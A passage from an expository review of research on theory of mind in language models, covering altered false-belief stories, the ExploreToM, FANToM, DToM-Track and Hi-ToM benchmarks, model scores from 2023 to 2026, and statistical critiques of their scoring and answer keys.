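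Models may answer questions about a character's beliefs without considering what the character has seen. *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (2023), by Natalie Shapira and colleagues, is named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's unconscious movements. Shapira and colleagues tested models on six theory-of-mind tasks. The models had some real successes but did worse on adversarial examples, which are stories altered so that superficial cues point to the wrong answer. Shapira and colleagues concluded that the models were relying on shallow heuristics.

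### Ten kinds of change

Eight edits to two stories are too few to show how common such failures are. Nickel, Schrewe and colleagues (2026) wrote seven new scenarios by hand for *Understanding Artificial Theory of Mind* and changed each in up to ten ways. Five of these kinds of change came from Ullman and five were new. Including true-belief versions and reversals in Kosinski's style, the set has 1,088 questions.

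They also compared having the model answer immediately with chain-of-thought prompting, in which it first wrote down what the character believed after each sentence of the story. The table gives average accuracy on the false-belief questions for six open models: Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 70B, Vicuna 33B, Yi 34B, Mixtral 8x7B and DBRX.

| Change to the story | Immediate answer | With chain of thought |
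|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2% | 89.6% |
| The question is about another character | 71.5% | 77.1% |
| Extra details that don't matter | 66.7% | 78.6% |
| The object changes state by itself | 55.7% | 43.6% |
| The character can generalise from past experience | 50.8% | 51.9% |
| The character filled or labelled the container | 45.9% | 50.4% |
| The container is transparent | 38.9% | 43.5% |
| The character can infer the contents from someone's tastes | 37.6% | 25.5% |
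| A known trickster gives misleading information | 36.1% | 61.1% |
| The character cannot interpret the label | 35.4% | 27.1% |
| "On" or a similar word replaces "in" | 32.9% | 24.2% |

Irrelevant details hardly affected the immediate answers, so the models were not just matching familiar wording. Accuracy fell most when the edit changed what the character could see, read or trust. Llama 3 70B answered every unaltered question correctly, but only 43% of those with a transparent container and 20% of those with a changed preposition. Asking about the other character, which had led GPT-3.5 to answer wrongly in Ullman's story, did not lower accuracy on average.

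Chain of thought helped most with the trickster. It made answers worse for four kinds of change, including the unreadable label, and for many control questions about the real state of the world. Nickel and colleagues suggest that an early detail, such as the fact that someone can't read, affects the answer less as the reasoning gets longer. Answers tended to be right when the reasoning was right, with correlations between 0.31 and 0.58 depending on the model. The researchers take this to mean that the models mostly followed their own reasoning and made their mistakes there, but the correlation could also arise if harder stories led to more errors in both the reasoning and the answers.

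There is little evidence on how any one change affects any one model. The percentages for single models move in steps of about 7 to 12 points, so each is based on roughly 8 to 14 questions. All six models date from 2023 or 2024. Nickel and colleagues collected no answers from people, which matters because some of the new items are hard. In one, Esther gets a gift box from her parents, shakes it, and can tell that it contains small things such as truffles or liquorice. The card says her parents are sure she will like it, and she once told them that she loves truffles and no other sweets. The expected answer is that she believes the box contains truffles, which requires her to reason about what her parents remember and intend. A model could get this wrong for several reasons other than relying on a memorised template.

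### Searching for stories that a model gets wrong

Ullman and Nickel chose their edits by hand. A program can look for a model's weak points automatically. Sclar, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Explore Theory-of-Mind*, built one called ExploreToM, which works in these steps:

1. A language model invents a setting, with names, rooms, objects, containers and topics of conversation that plausibly belong together.
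2. A hand-written program supplies the actions from which it can build a plot. People can enter or leave a room, move an object, change it in some way (by salting an apple, say) or tell each other things in private or in public. Someone may also watch in secret, or be too distracted to notice. After each action the program updates the facts and every character's beliefs.
3. The program builds a story three actions at a time. For each partial story it generates questions, works out the answers from its own record, and asks the target model.
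4. It extends the most promising partial stories first, where promising means that the model is doing badly and the story is likely to meet the user's requirements, such as the number of people in it.
5. A language model can then turn the bare list of actions into ordinary prose. Sclar and colleagues used the bare lists for testing because the rewriting sometimes introduced ambiguity.

Step 4 uses A*, a standard search method that gives each partial story $s$ a score and prefers the lowest:

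$$f(s) = g(s) + h(s), \qquad h(s) = \alpha\left(1 - \frac{r}{P}\right)$$

Here $g(s)$ is the model's accuracy on the questions about $s$. To compute $h(s)$, the program tries $P = 50$ random continuations and counts how many, $r$, satisfy the requirements. Sclar and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.1, so the model's accuracy usually outweighs $h(s)$. The search could evaluate up to 50 partial stories for each story it produced.

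A search is useful because most random stories don't test theory of mind. Sclar and colleagues generated stories at random from entrances, exits and moves, and in at least 78% of them every belief question had the same answer for every character.

In December 2024, Sclar and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o on stories selected to be difficult for each model. The paper's abstract reports accuracy as low as 0% for Llama and 9% for GPT-4o, each the lowest of 18 results for that model. The researchers used nine sets of permitted actions, each with and without secret watchers and distracted characters, and produced 90 stories for each combination. Llama scored 0% when characters could enter, leave and move an object between containers, and the stories could include secret watchers and distracted characters. It scored 18% with the same actions when the stories could not include them.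 GPT-4o scored 9% when characters could also carry objects to another room. With other sets of actions, scores reached 75% for Llama and 77% for GPT-4o. In a random sample of 1,000 questions from all the stories selected for each model, Llama scored 57% and GPT-4o 61%.

Even the 61% is not an estimate of how often GPT-4o misreads a story, since the search kept the stories on which it did badly. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly and its mistakes are purely random. The chance that it gets two or fewer right on a story with five questions is

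$$\sum_{k=0}^{2}\binom{5}{k}(0.8)^k(0.2)^{5-k} \approx 0.058$$

Among 50 such stories, the chance of finding at least one that bad is $1-(1-0.058)^{50} \approx 0.95$. Anyone who kept only the worst story would therefore almost always report an accuracy of 40% or less for a model that is right 80% of the time.

Stories in ExploreToM that were selected against one model were also hard for the others, so bad luck of this kind can't account for most of the difficulty. GPT-4o scored 68% on stories selected against Llama and 61% on those selected against itself. Llama scored 60% on stories selected against GPT-4o and 57% on those selected against itself. If the search had mostly collected one model's chance errors, the other model would have done far better. The labels also seem sound. When people answered 100 questions about 12 of the bare stories, 99% of their answers matched the program's.

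A large part of what ExploreToM finds is trouble with following events, so the low scores are less clear evidence of how well models track beliefs. Every character would give the same answer to about half of the questions, so a model could answer these by keeping a correct record of events. The models did worse on these questions than on those where characters' answers differed. GPT-4o answered 37% of them correctly, compared with 58% of the others, and Llama answered 31%, compared with 49%.

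### Test stories in the training data

Kosinski had a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis write the stories in August 2021 to keep them out of the models' training data, which was collected before September of that year. He also argues that remembering the answer to a similar story would not be enough, since the model would have to adapt it to three controls and four reversals.

That protection lasts only until the stories are public. Kosinski put them online, and Ullman printed the altered versions in full and explained what the right answer should be. Both papers may be in the training data of any model trained on later web text. Ullman anticipated this and declined to publish a program for generating more variants because developers could train on its output. In a footnote, Ullman apologises to future researchers for the damage the paper was likely to do.

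Changing a story's names and objects protects against memorised wording, but a model can still rely on a memorised plot. Practice with a type of story can raise a model's accuracy substantially. Sclar and colleagues trained the small Llama 3.1 8B on 79,700 examples built from ExploreToM's stories, each a story with a question and its answer. Its accuracy rose from 68% to 95% on ToMi and from 30% to 59% on Hi-ToM, a similar test with more deeply nested beliefs. On FANToM, which uses long conversations, its accuracy stayed below 1%. Sclar and colleagues attribute this to length, since FANToM's texts can exceed 1,000 tokens and no training example had more than 300.

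A high ToMi score may therefore reflect practice more than general belief tracking. The practice did carry over to some extent, because the trained model also did well on ExploreToM stories with more people and actions than any it had trained on. Memorised stories can't explain everything that happens inside a model, because the general mismatch detection that Sahin and colleagues found also operates on problems that use no natural language.

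### What a failure shows

Ullman argues that a few failures should count for more than a high average. Suppose a machine answers a hundred small multiplications correctly, such as 5 × 5, but can't do 213 × 261. The obvious conclusion is that it has memorised the small products, not that it has learned 99% of multiplication. A model that says Sam expects chocolate in a bag she can see through would likewise have learned how such stories usually end.

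Kosinski replies that Ullman's examples came from two of the 40 tasks, so they can't show how often models fail. He also argues that no number of failures can prove an ability is absent. A child may miss a question in an intelligence test because they don't know what a regatta is, and GPT-3.5 may have failed the transparent-bag story because it had a poor grasp of transparency. The findings of Pi and colleagues on transparent containers support this explanation, but it applies to only some of the edits. Understanding that Sam believes her friend, or that she knows what she put in the bag herself, doesn't require picturing a scene. And working out what someone can see is part of following their beliefs, so a model that can't do it will mispredict people even if the failure is attributed to a different skill.

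Human results count against Ullman's assumption that the edits would not matter to anyone with a theory of mind. When Strachan and colleagues gave edits of this type to 757 people, the GPT models did poorly, as expected, but the people also failed on half of the edits. These adults surely have theory of mind, so some of the edited stories must also measure something else, such as attention to physical detail. A model's failure rate is therefore hard to interpret without a human failure rate on the same items.

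Another of Strachan and colleagues' experiments shows that rewording a question can reverse the conclusion about a model's ability. In a faux pas story, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa comes round, calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will replace them. The model is asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the expected answer is no. GPT-4 scored well below people on this test, usually answering that the story didn't include this information. When the researchers asked instead whether it was *more likely* that Lisa knew or didn't know, GPT-4 gave the expected answer every time. It had already been making the inference but had avoided committing to it.

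Llama 2 70B did better than people on the original question, but the right answer to that question is always no. Strachan and colleagues then wrote new stories in three versions, in which the speaker's remark suggested ignorance, suggested knowledge, or gave no hint. People and GPT-4 changed their answers accordingly. Llama 2's answers didn't differ between the knowledge and no-hint versions, so its high score on the original question probably came from a tendency to answer that the speaker didn't know.

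Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a letter to PNAS about Kosinski's paper, borrow a principle from research on animals: don't credit an animal with a higher mental faculty if a lower one would explain what it does. They suspect that developers trained newer models on theory-of-mind tests, because scores rose so suddenly, though they give no direct evidence. They propose checking this with the transparent container, because a model trained on false-belief stories should attribute false beliefs to characters who have none. But a model that doesn't understand transparency would make the same mistake, which weakens the check. Their other proposal seems better. It asks for tests whose whole pattern is new, instead of familiar plots with different names, and for several independent kinds of evidence before anyone attributes theory of mind to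 a model.

Researchers disagree partly about what they are testing. In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025), Ullman, Jennifer Hu and Felix Sosa argue that some want to know whether models behave as people do, while others want to know whether models compute the answer as people do. If the question is about behaviour, GPT-4's score on ordinary false-belief stories is a success, and errors that people also make count in its favour. If it is about computation, a perfect score could still come from a process people don't use, and altered stories matter because different processes should fail in different cases.

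Kosinski, Ullman, Strachan, Nickel and Sclar all tested models released by the end of 2024, and later systems may well handle these edits. Reasoning models already seem more robust, according to *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026). Ullman expected newer models to pass but held that this would not settle whether they have theory of mind. People have independent reasons to think that other people's minds work like their own, so a test that is good evidence about a child can be weak evidence about a program.

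## Following who knows what in a conversation

The narrator of a story can give away what a character knows. Kim (2023), in *Does GPT-4 have theory of mind capabilities?*, cites a test story that includes the statement that Carlos "does not currently know where the apple is". A model that reads this hardly needs to work out what Carlos saw. A conversation transcript has no narrator, so a reader has to notice who was there when something was said.

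*FANToM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023) is a test of about 10,000 questions built from conversations. The characters have just met and make small talk about a topic such as pets or retirement. People come and go while the others carry on, and anyone who is away misses what is said unless somebody repeats it later.

A language model wrote the conversations one subtopic at a time. Between subtopics, randomly chosen characters left or joined, giving excuses from a list of 64, such as an expiring parking meter. Whenever someone joined, GPT-4 listed what the others had said before then and not mentioned since. It then wrote questions about that information and answered each one twice. The answer based on the part of the conversation the newcomer missed gives the facts, and the answer based on the part they heard gives the newcomer's belief. Crowdworkers checked all the conversations.

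### One conversation, six forms of question

In one of the published samples, Sabrina asks Anna about her most challenging workout. Anna describes trying CrossFit and says she stayed motivated by reminding herself why she wanted to get fit. Then Gina arrives. They discuss workout playlists, and Anna says upbeat songs energize her.

The factual question is how Anna motivated herself when workouts were difficult. FANToM turns it into six forms of question about the characters:

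| Form | Question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Belief, free answer | How does Gina believe Anna motivated herself? | With upbeat songs |
| Belief, two choices | The same question, with both answers offered | With upbeat songs |
| Answerability, list | Who knows the correct answer to the factual question? | Sabrina and Anna |
| Answerability, yes or no | Does Gina know the correct answer to it? | No |
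| Information access, list | Anna reminded herself why she wanted to get fit. Who knows this? | Sabrina and Anna |
| Information access, yes or no | Does Sabrina know this? | Yes |

The answerability questions take one more step than the information access questions, because the model has to find the answer before it can identify who knows it.

Kim and colleagues made sure the wrong answer to a belief question shares more words with the conversation than the right one does. A model that finds the most relevant passage and repeats it will therefore be wrong about Gina. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 seems to have done something like this. It had the best score of any model on the factual questions (77.6 on a measure of word overlap with the correct answer), but only 29.3% of its free-form answers about beliefs were right.

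### The "All" score

FANToM's main measure is the "All" score. A model gets credit for a set of questions about one piece of information only if it is right in every form except the free answer, which leaves five. If a model is right 90% of the time in each form, and its errors are independent, it gets credit for

$$0.9^5 \approx 0.59$$

or 59% of the sets. The real rule is harsher, because the yes-or-no questions come up once for each character. With four characters, a set has eight of those, two lists and one choice between beliefs, and $0.9^{11}$ is only about 0.31.

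The argument for such a strict rule is that every form of the question depends on who is aware of the information. A model that picks the right belief for Gina but lists her among the people who know how Anna motivated herself has given inconsistent answers. Kim and colleagues call this kind of success illusory, since the right answer evidently didn't come from consistently tracking what Gina had heard.

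GPT-4 contradicted itself a good deal. These are its June 2023 results on the short version of the test, which includes only the relevant part of each conversation, when it answered immediately:

| Form | GPT-4, June 2023 |
|---|---|
| Belief, two choices | 73.3% |
| Answerability, yes or no | 85.9% |
| Answerability, list | 37.8% |
| Information access, yes or no | 90.3% |
| Information access, list | 36.4% |
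| "All" | 12.3% |

The difficulty of the list questions explains only part of the difference. Listing the right people out of four takes four correct decisions, whereas guessing between two beliefs succeeds half the time. But four independent decisions at GPT-4's yes-or-no accuracy would give about 54% on the answerability lists and 66% on the information access lists. GPT-4 scored well below that, so something about having to produce a list made the same judgement less reliable.

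Judging consistency requires knowing whether errors on the different forms of question fall in the same sets, because low scores on separate forms don't show inconsistency by themselves. People were right on 93.8% of the belief choices and 90.6% of each kind of list. They would have got everything right in 77% of the sets if their errors had been independent, and in 90.6% if the errors had overlapped as much as possible. The actual figure was 87.5%, so their errors were concentrated in a few conversations, as one would expect if a reader had misjudged who was present. GPT-4 got every answerability question right in 28.6% of sets and every information access question right in 29.0%. Its "All" score would be about 6% with independent errors and 28.6% with the greatest possible overlap. Its actual score of 12.3% is much closer to the figure for independent errors. This is only a rough check,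 but it is better evidence of inconsistency than the low total.

GPT-4's results look more like an unreliable ability than a complete absence of one, although Kim and colleagues write that the capacity "has not yet emerged in any manner". For a given character, the model's answers about answerability and information access agreed 66.8% of the time, and it answered all six forms correctly for 53.2% of characters. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* likewise suggests that requiring every answer to be right accentuates the inconsistency of models not trained to reason at length.

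### What people scored

Researchers have interpreted the human score of 87.5% in two ways. In *PDDL-MIND*, a study of how much an external record of events helps models on FANToM and similar tests, Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) treat it as an average over single questions. Lukas Frei, who ran part of FANToM on newer models in 2026, treats it as the "All" score.

Frei is right. The original paper reports a human score of 87.5% for answering all question types in a set correctly, and it gives the score for each type separately. People answered 32 sets, so these scores correspond to 28 fully correct sets, 30 correct belief choices, and 29 correct lists of each kind. The three separate scores average 91.7%, which is the human score in another version of the paper by Yi and colleagues.

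However, the figure comes from 11 student volunteers, with only one person answering each set. They also didn't answer the yes-or-no questions, and including those could only have lowered their "All" score or left it the same.

### Scores from 2023 to 2026

In 2023, GPT-4 scored 12.3%, or 26.6% when it wrote out its reasoning first. Flan-T5-XL, a small Google model, reached 53.7% after Kim and colleagues trained it on FANToM conversations. On the full conversations, where a model also has to find the relevant part, GPT-4 fell to 4.5%, or 15.4% with reasoning.

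Scores also vary a lot between evaluations. Kim and colleagues list a second GPT-4 score, for October 2023, of only 4.1%. GPT-4o scored 2.0% in 2024, according to FANToM's online repository. In *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models*, Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o with questions on a sample of 64 conversations, and it scored 11.1%, or 40.7% with chain of thought. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, scored 37.9% at its highest effort setting.

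In the 2026 rerun, Frei reported 67.4% for GPT-5.5 and more than 60% for Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Frei compared these scores with 87.5% for people and 12.3% for GPT-4. Models have clearly improved a lot, but several differences make it hard to say by how much.

First, for a model that writes out its working before it answers, GPT-4's 26.6% is a fairer baseline than its 12.3%.

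Frei also replaced the program that marked the answers in 2023 with a small language model, GPT-5.4 nano, because simple programs can misjudge replies with unexpected wording. The 2023 program looked for words such as "yes" or "knows" in replies to the yes-or-no questions, and judged free answers by which of two prepared answers they most resembled. Some of GPT-4's failures may therefore have been marking errors, since under the "All" rule one correct answer marked wrong is enough to fail the whole set.

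To save time and money, Frei used 174 of the 870 question sets and kept the original mix of sets in which a character missed something and sets in which nobody did. The second kind is much easier. GPT-4o's 2.0% in the repository is for the first kind alone, and it scored 45.5% on the second. If a quarter of the sets were easy, pooling the two would raise GPT-4o's score to

$$0.75 \times 2.0\% + 0.25 \times 45.5\% \approx 12.9\%$$

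without any improvement in the model. Frei may have kept them apart. No whole number of sets out of 174 comes to 67.4% (117 sets would be 67.2% and 118 would be 67.8%), so that score probably covers only some of them.

FANToM has been public since 2023. The repository includes a request to use it only for evaluation, but its conversations could still have ended up in the training data of later models, and Flan-T5-XL's 53.7% shows how much training on them can raise scores.

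The gap between GPT-5.5 and people is uncertain too. The human score is based on only 32 sets, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 72% to 95%. For GPT-5.5, the interval would be roughly 60% to 74%, even if all 174 sets counted. People probably did better, but perhaps not by 20 points, and they had fewer forms to get right.

### Latecomers and silent listeners

Frei found that the newer models, like those in 2023, were better at choosing between two beliefs than at listing everyone who knew something. Their errors were often of two kinds.

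Models sometimes treated a latecomer as knowing what had been said before they arrived. In one conversation, Josue tells the group that volunteer work in an Ecuadorian village made him rethink what mattered to him. Nathaniel arrives later and talks about one of his own experiences. Claude Opus 4.8 answered as if Nathaniel knew Josue's story because Josue had told it to the group. The model had all the information about who was present and when, but it treated the group as having the same members throughout.

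The other mistake was to require explicit confirmation. Cheyenne, Jada and Cash are discussing support networks when Tatianna joins and explains how she has used her experience of overcoming challenges to help others. Jada replies that this is turning a challenge into an opportunity. GPT-5.5 did not attribute that belief to Cash because Cash never confirmed it. Frei considers it enough that Cash heard the exchange. That is correct under the usual update rule, which assumes that people believe whatever they hear. In real life, people sometimes stop listening or disagree silently, so this answer is less clearly a mistake than the one about Nathaniel.

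Crediting latecomers wrongly adds names to a list, while demanding confirmation wrongly leaves them out. In 2023 most models were more prone to adding names. When they wrote out their reasoning, they wrongly included fewer people, but most of them also wrongly left out more. Frei describes a fairly persistent tendency in the 2026 models to leave people out.

### When the answer key is in doubt

One item Frei examined has a doubtful answer key. Collin describes his family's New Year's Eve tradition while Elena is there, and Elena then leaves. Later Nina comes in and says she is back, and Collin greets her as Elena. The question is whether Collin believes that Nina knows about the tradition. According to the key, he believes she doesn't, because Nina wasn't there when he described it. The model answered that he believes she does, because he seems to have taken her for Elena.

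The model's answer is defensible if we take the transcript at face value, because Collin thinks he is talking to someone who heard about the tradition. But the question could be about either the woman in front of him or the person he thinks of as Nina, who as far as he knows is somewhere else and has never heard of it. Philosophers call these the *de re* and *de dicto* readings of a belief. The model's answer fits the first reading, and the answer key fits the second.

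The mix-up may also be an error by the program that wrote the dialogue. In the instructions for adding a character to a conversation, the character "comes back after leaving", which could be why Nina announces a return. In the next line, she is greeted as the person who had actually left. A reader who treats the greeting as an error will agree with the answer key.

Either way, the model's "wrong" answer is poor evidence that it had lost track of anyone. It would have been marked right if it had ignored the greeting, but to give its answer for the reason it gave, it had to register that Elena heard about the tradition and that Collin used her name for Nina.

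A reader of Frei's results raised a more general version of this problem. The answer key depends on who had access to the information, while the model's answer depends on who Collin thinks he is talking to, so the two could disagree even if the model followed the conversation perfectly. Frei agreed and suggested that tests might need to assess the reasoning behind an answer as well as the answer. That would help with Collin, but a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced its answer. The reader suggested first establishing how the model understands the participants, then judging whether it tracked their beliefs consistently. For example, a tester could ask the model who Collin thinks has just come in, and mark the belief question based on its reply.

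This doesn't excuse every failure, because an alternative reading needs some support in the text. Frei's account of the conversation about Ecuador gives no reason to think that Nathaniel had heard the story.

Nobody knows how many of FANToM's answer keys are doubtful. Only one person answered each set, so we can't tell from the human results whether an answer marked wrong came from a careless reader or a bad key. Even a few bad keys would matter under the "All" rule. If one key in a hundred were wrong, and the wrong keys were scattered at random, about 11% of sets with twelve questions would contain at least one. A model that understood every conversation would then score about 89%, close to what the students scored.

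Asking several people the same question would help find such items. Kim and colleagues did this in a 2025 paper for BigToM, a different test, after finding errors and incoherent stories in it. They had 510 people online re-annotate a random sample of 600 scenarios and kept only the 249 with more than 90% agreement.

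## Beliefs that change and beliefs about beliefs

The latecomers in FANToM miss a piece of information. In other cases, a character starts a conversation with a false belief and is corrected halfway through, but the old belief can still matter. A customer who has just learned that a restaurant needs a day's notice may already have told her friends to come tonight. To explain why they turn up, a model has to recall what she believed earlier. A model also has to track characters' beliefs about each other's beliefs.

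### Recalling an earlier belief

Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez (2026), in *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem*, built a test called DToM-Track from conversations in which Llama 3 70B plays both characters. In one scenario, Alex wants to book an anniversary dinner and assumes the restaurant takes same-day bookings. Ben, the manager, knows it requires 24 hours' notice. In the plan for the conversation, Alex learns this at turn 4.

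At every turn the model writes a private thought ("I believe that…") and then a spoken line. The other character receives only the spoken line. At the planned turn, the model has to replace the old belief with the new one and signal the change with a phrase such as "Actually…" or "Wait…". The researchers therefore have a record of who believed what at each turn, and they turn it into questions with four possible answers. This gave 5,794 questions, which they put to six models:

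| What the question is about | Questions | Average accuracy | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the belief changed | 591 | 67.5% | 47.2%, 77.8% |
| The belief after the change | 527 | 63.9% | 55.0%, 71.3% |
| A mental state at a given turn | 1,807 | 50.1% | 30.2%, 65.5% |
| What one character thinks the other believes | 768 | 47.2% | 34.0%, 62.0% |
| A false belief | 1,761 | 44.7% | 34.0%, 59.2% |
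| The belief before the change | 340 | 27.7% | 12.1%, 40.9% |

Overall accuracy ranged from 35.7% for Llama 3.2 3B to 63.3% for Llama 3.3 70B. Every model did far worse on the belief before the change than on the belief after it. Nguyen and colleagues compare this to interference in human memory, where new information makes older information harder to retrieve. They think the gap reflects how models represent and retrieve past beliefs, not just model size, because the larger models show it too.

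The two smallest models scored 12.1% and 15.6% on earlier beliefs, well below the 25% they would get by guessing. They must have favored a particular wrong answer, probably the new belief, which is one of the choices in the published example. Interference would explain this, but so would a simpler habit of looking up the turn mentioned in the question. The question is worded "before the update at turn 4", and turn 4 contains the new belief. The same habit gives the right answer to questions about the belief after the change or at a given turn, and the models did better on both. Asking about the earlier belief without mentioning a turn would help separate the two explanations.

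The argument about model size is weak. Accuracy on earlier beliefs was below 16% for the two models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, 30% for the 14-billion-parameter model, and about 40% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large. The gap between the two kinds of belief fell from 46 points in Llama 3.1 8B to 26 in Mistral Large. Most of the six models date from 2024, so these results don't show whether the gap persists in current models.

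The questions have problems as well. Language models wrote the conversations and also checked them, and no people answered the questions for comparison. A conversation passed the check if the verifying model found every planned change and the F1 score was above 0.5. F1 combines the share of planned changes that the verifier found, here 100%, with the share $P$ of its finds that were in the plan:

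$$F_1 = \frac{2P}{1+P} > 0.5 \quad\Rightarrow\quad P > \tfrac{1}{3}$$

A conversation with one planned change could therefore pass even if the verifier had also found an unplanned one, which might make the recorded answer wrong. The question template is also vague, because it asks for Alex's "belief" before the update and Alex has several. If the tested models saw only the spoken lines, they had to guess any belief that Alex never voiced. But faults like these should mostly push scores towards 25%, not down to 12%, so the small models' bias against the earlier belief is probably real, though it is less clear that memory is the cause.

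DynToM, a test introduced in *Towards Dynamic Theory of Mind* (2025), follows characters' mental states through a series of linked scenes. People validated its scenarios and questions. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, gave the test to three small open models. Qwen 2.5 7B scored 35.7%, Llama 3.1 8B scored 19.7%, and GPT-oss 20B scored 13.0%, about what guessing would give with seven or eight options. Llama improved to 32.6% when it first saw up to four answered questions about the same characters, so its unaided score understated what it could do. Questions about change are evidently not always harder, since Qwen scored 7.3 points higher on questions about how mental states are related and how they change than on questions that only asked it to identify one.

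Newer models also struggle to explain why a character's mental state changed. *Beyond Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best general-purpose model on these DynToM questions, answered 43.75% correctly. The paper's own system, which keeps an explicit history of each character's mental states, answered 97.5% correctly. The comparison is uneven because the system was designed for this kind of reasoning, but its score suggests that most of the questions are answerable.

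*LF-VideoQA* (2026) applies similar record-keeping to whole films. A language model, Qwen3.5-27B, goes through a film scene by scene and lists the events and who witnessed each one. It then updates its record of what each character has been told, has inferred and wrongly believes, as well as what they think every other character believes and how they came to think so. The method allows questions about material far longer than a ten-turn conversation, but a mistake in an early scene can carry over into every later one.

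### The update rule for nested beliefs

The update rule for a single character's belief extends to beliefs about beliefs. Let $b_{a,b}(t)$ be the place where Ann ($a$) thinks Bob ($b$) thinks the object is after event $t$. Then

$$b_{a,b}(t) = \begin{cases} x_t & \text{if Ann sees or hears that Bob learned at event } t \text{ where the object is} \\ b_{a,b}(t-1) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Ann's view of Bob's belief changes only if she notices that Bob saw the object move. It isn't enough for her to see the move herself, or for Bob to see it without her noticing. At third order, where Ann tracks what Bob thinks a third person believes, she has to notice that Bob noticed that the third person saw the move.

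Suppose Lena, Omar and Theo are in a kitchen where everyone can see who else is present, and all the containers stay shut.

| Event | Keys | Lena thinks | Lena thinks Omar thinks | Lena thinks Omar thinks Theo thinks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Omar puts the keys in the drawer while the others watch. | drawer | drawer | drawer | drawer |
| 2. Theo leaves, and Omar moves the keys to the tin while Lena watches. | tin | tin | tin | drawer |
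| 3. Omar leaves, and Lena moves the keys to the cupboard. | cupboard | cupboard | tin | drawer |
| 4. Lena leaves. Theo comes back, finds the keys and puts them on the shelf. Omar sees this through the window, unnoticed. | shelf | cupboard | tin | drawer |

The answer to the third-order question is the drawer, because Lena saw Theo leave before the keys went into the tin, and she knows that Omar saw him leave too. In fact, Theo and Omar both know that the keys are on the shelf, and Omar knows that Theo knows this.

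Each step of this question depends on a different event. Event 3 settles what Lena thinks, event 2 what she thinks Omar thinks, and event 1 the full chain. If all three people had stayed to watch the last move, the question would have been just as long, but that one move would have settled every step. A reader could then ignore the names and say where the keys were. You, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief Nesting*, use this difference to define a question's effective order. If $s_j$ is the latest event that settles the belief described by the first $j$ names in a chain of $k$, the effective order is the number of different events:

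$$r = |\{s_1, \dots, s_k\}| \le k$$

In the kitchen story $r = 3$. In the version where everyone stays, $r = 1$.

### Hi-ToM and the comparison with adults

*Hi-ToM* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023) is the main test of deeply nested beliefs. It uses generated stories in which five people enter a room, may move an object one after another, and leave. In half of the stories, some of them then make deceptive claims about where the object is, publicly or privately. Listeners believe a speaker only if the speaker left the room after they did and so might know more. Each story comes with five questions, from where the object really is (order 0) to where one person thinks a second thinks a third thinks a fourth thinks it is (order 4). Each question has 15 answer choices.

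In June 2023 GPT-4 answered 58% of the questions correctly, or 60% when it explained its reasoning, and the other three models did worse. On a stricter score that He and colleagues also used, which counts an answer only if the model got every lower-order question about the story right, results fell from nearly perfect at order 0 to nearly zero at order 4. GPT-4's fourth-order answer matched its first-order answer in 59.8% of cases, although the correct answers matched in only 22.2%. The wording of the questions was probably not the obstacle, at least for later models, because *Mind Your Theory* (2024) found that GPT-4o could identify the order of a question almost perfectly, with or without the story.

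Street, Siy and colleagues (2026) reached a much more favourable conclusion about GPT-4 in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, which first appeared as a preprint in 2024. Their study uses seven handwritten stories about situations such as a surprise, a death or an affair. The models and 29,259 British respondents judged statements about the characters' mental states as true or false. Street and colleagues also count the reader's own mental state, so their order 2 is Hi-ToM's order 1.

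| Order, counting the reader | GPT-4 | Flan-PaLM | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| 3 | 95% | 95% | 93% |
| 4 | 73% | 79% | 82% |
| 5 | 82% | 77% | 98% |
| 6 | 93% | 71% | 82% |
| All | 89% | 84% | 90% |

Guessing explains some of the contrast with Hi-ToM, because a random guess is right half the time on a true-or-false statement but only one time in 15 on Hi-ToM. If GPT-4 guessed at random whenever it could not work out an answer, it worked out about 78% of the answers on the true-or-false test and 55% on Hi-ToM, which is still a large gap.

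The stories also help explain the difference between results on Street's test and on Hi-ToM. You et al. analyzed Street's statements with the help of a language model and found an average effective order of only 2.0, even at the highest level. At the top two levels, some verbs are side by side rather than nested, so the real depth is three or four. Of the 21 true statements with at least three nested beliefs, 10 describe a mental state that the story gives outright, so a model can get them right by finding the sentence. Hi-ToM's stories never state a nested belief outright, and its rule about whom to trust is artificial.

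The adult scores are also easy to misread. Street and colleagues gave each statement a single human answer, the one that the majority chose, in each of four versions of the task. About 52 people answered each version of each statement. If every one of them had a 60% chance of being right, independently of the others, the majority would be right with probability

$$\sum_{k=27}^{52}\binom{52}{k}(0.6)^k(0.4)^{52-k} \approx 0.91$$

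The adults' 90% could therefore have come from individuals who did only a little better than chance, so it doesn't show how well a typical adult did or whether GPT-4 matched one. GPT-4 led the adults at order 6 by six answers out of 56, a difference that isn't statistically significant, although the abstract describes GPT-4 as exceeding adult performance there.

Hi-ToM has its own problems, and they affect how to read current scores. According to You and colleagues, only 3 of its 120 fourth-order questions depend on four different events. In 85% of them the right answer is also the answer to a shorter version of the question or the object's actual location. The published data include every question twice, with different prompts, and for 138 of the 600 questions the two copies have different "correct" answers. A model that answers both copies alike will be marked wrong on one of them, so it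 can score at most

$$1 - \frac{138}{1200} = 88.5\%$$

In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's o3 scored 74.7%, though its score varied with the amount of reasoning. In September 2026, in tests by You and colleagues, newer models reasoned step by step, and GPT-6 Sol scored 80.3% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 79.8%. Those two scores may be close to the maximum the answer key allows.

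### How far people and current models get

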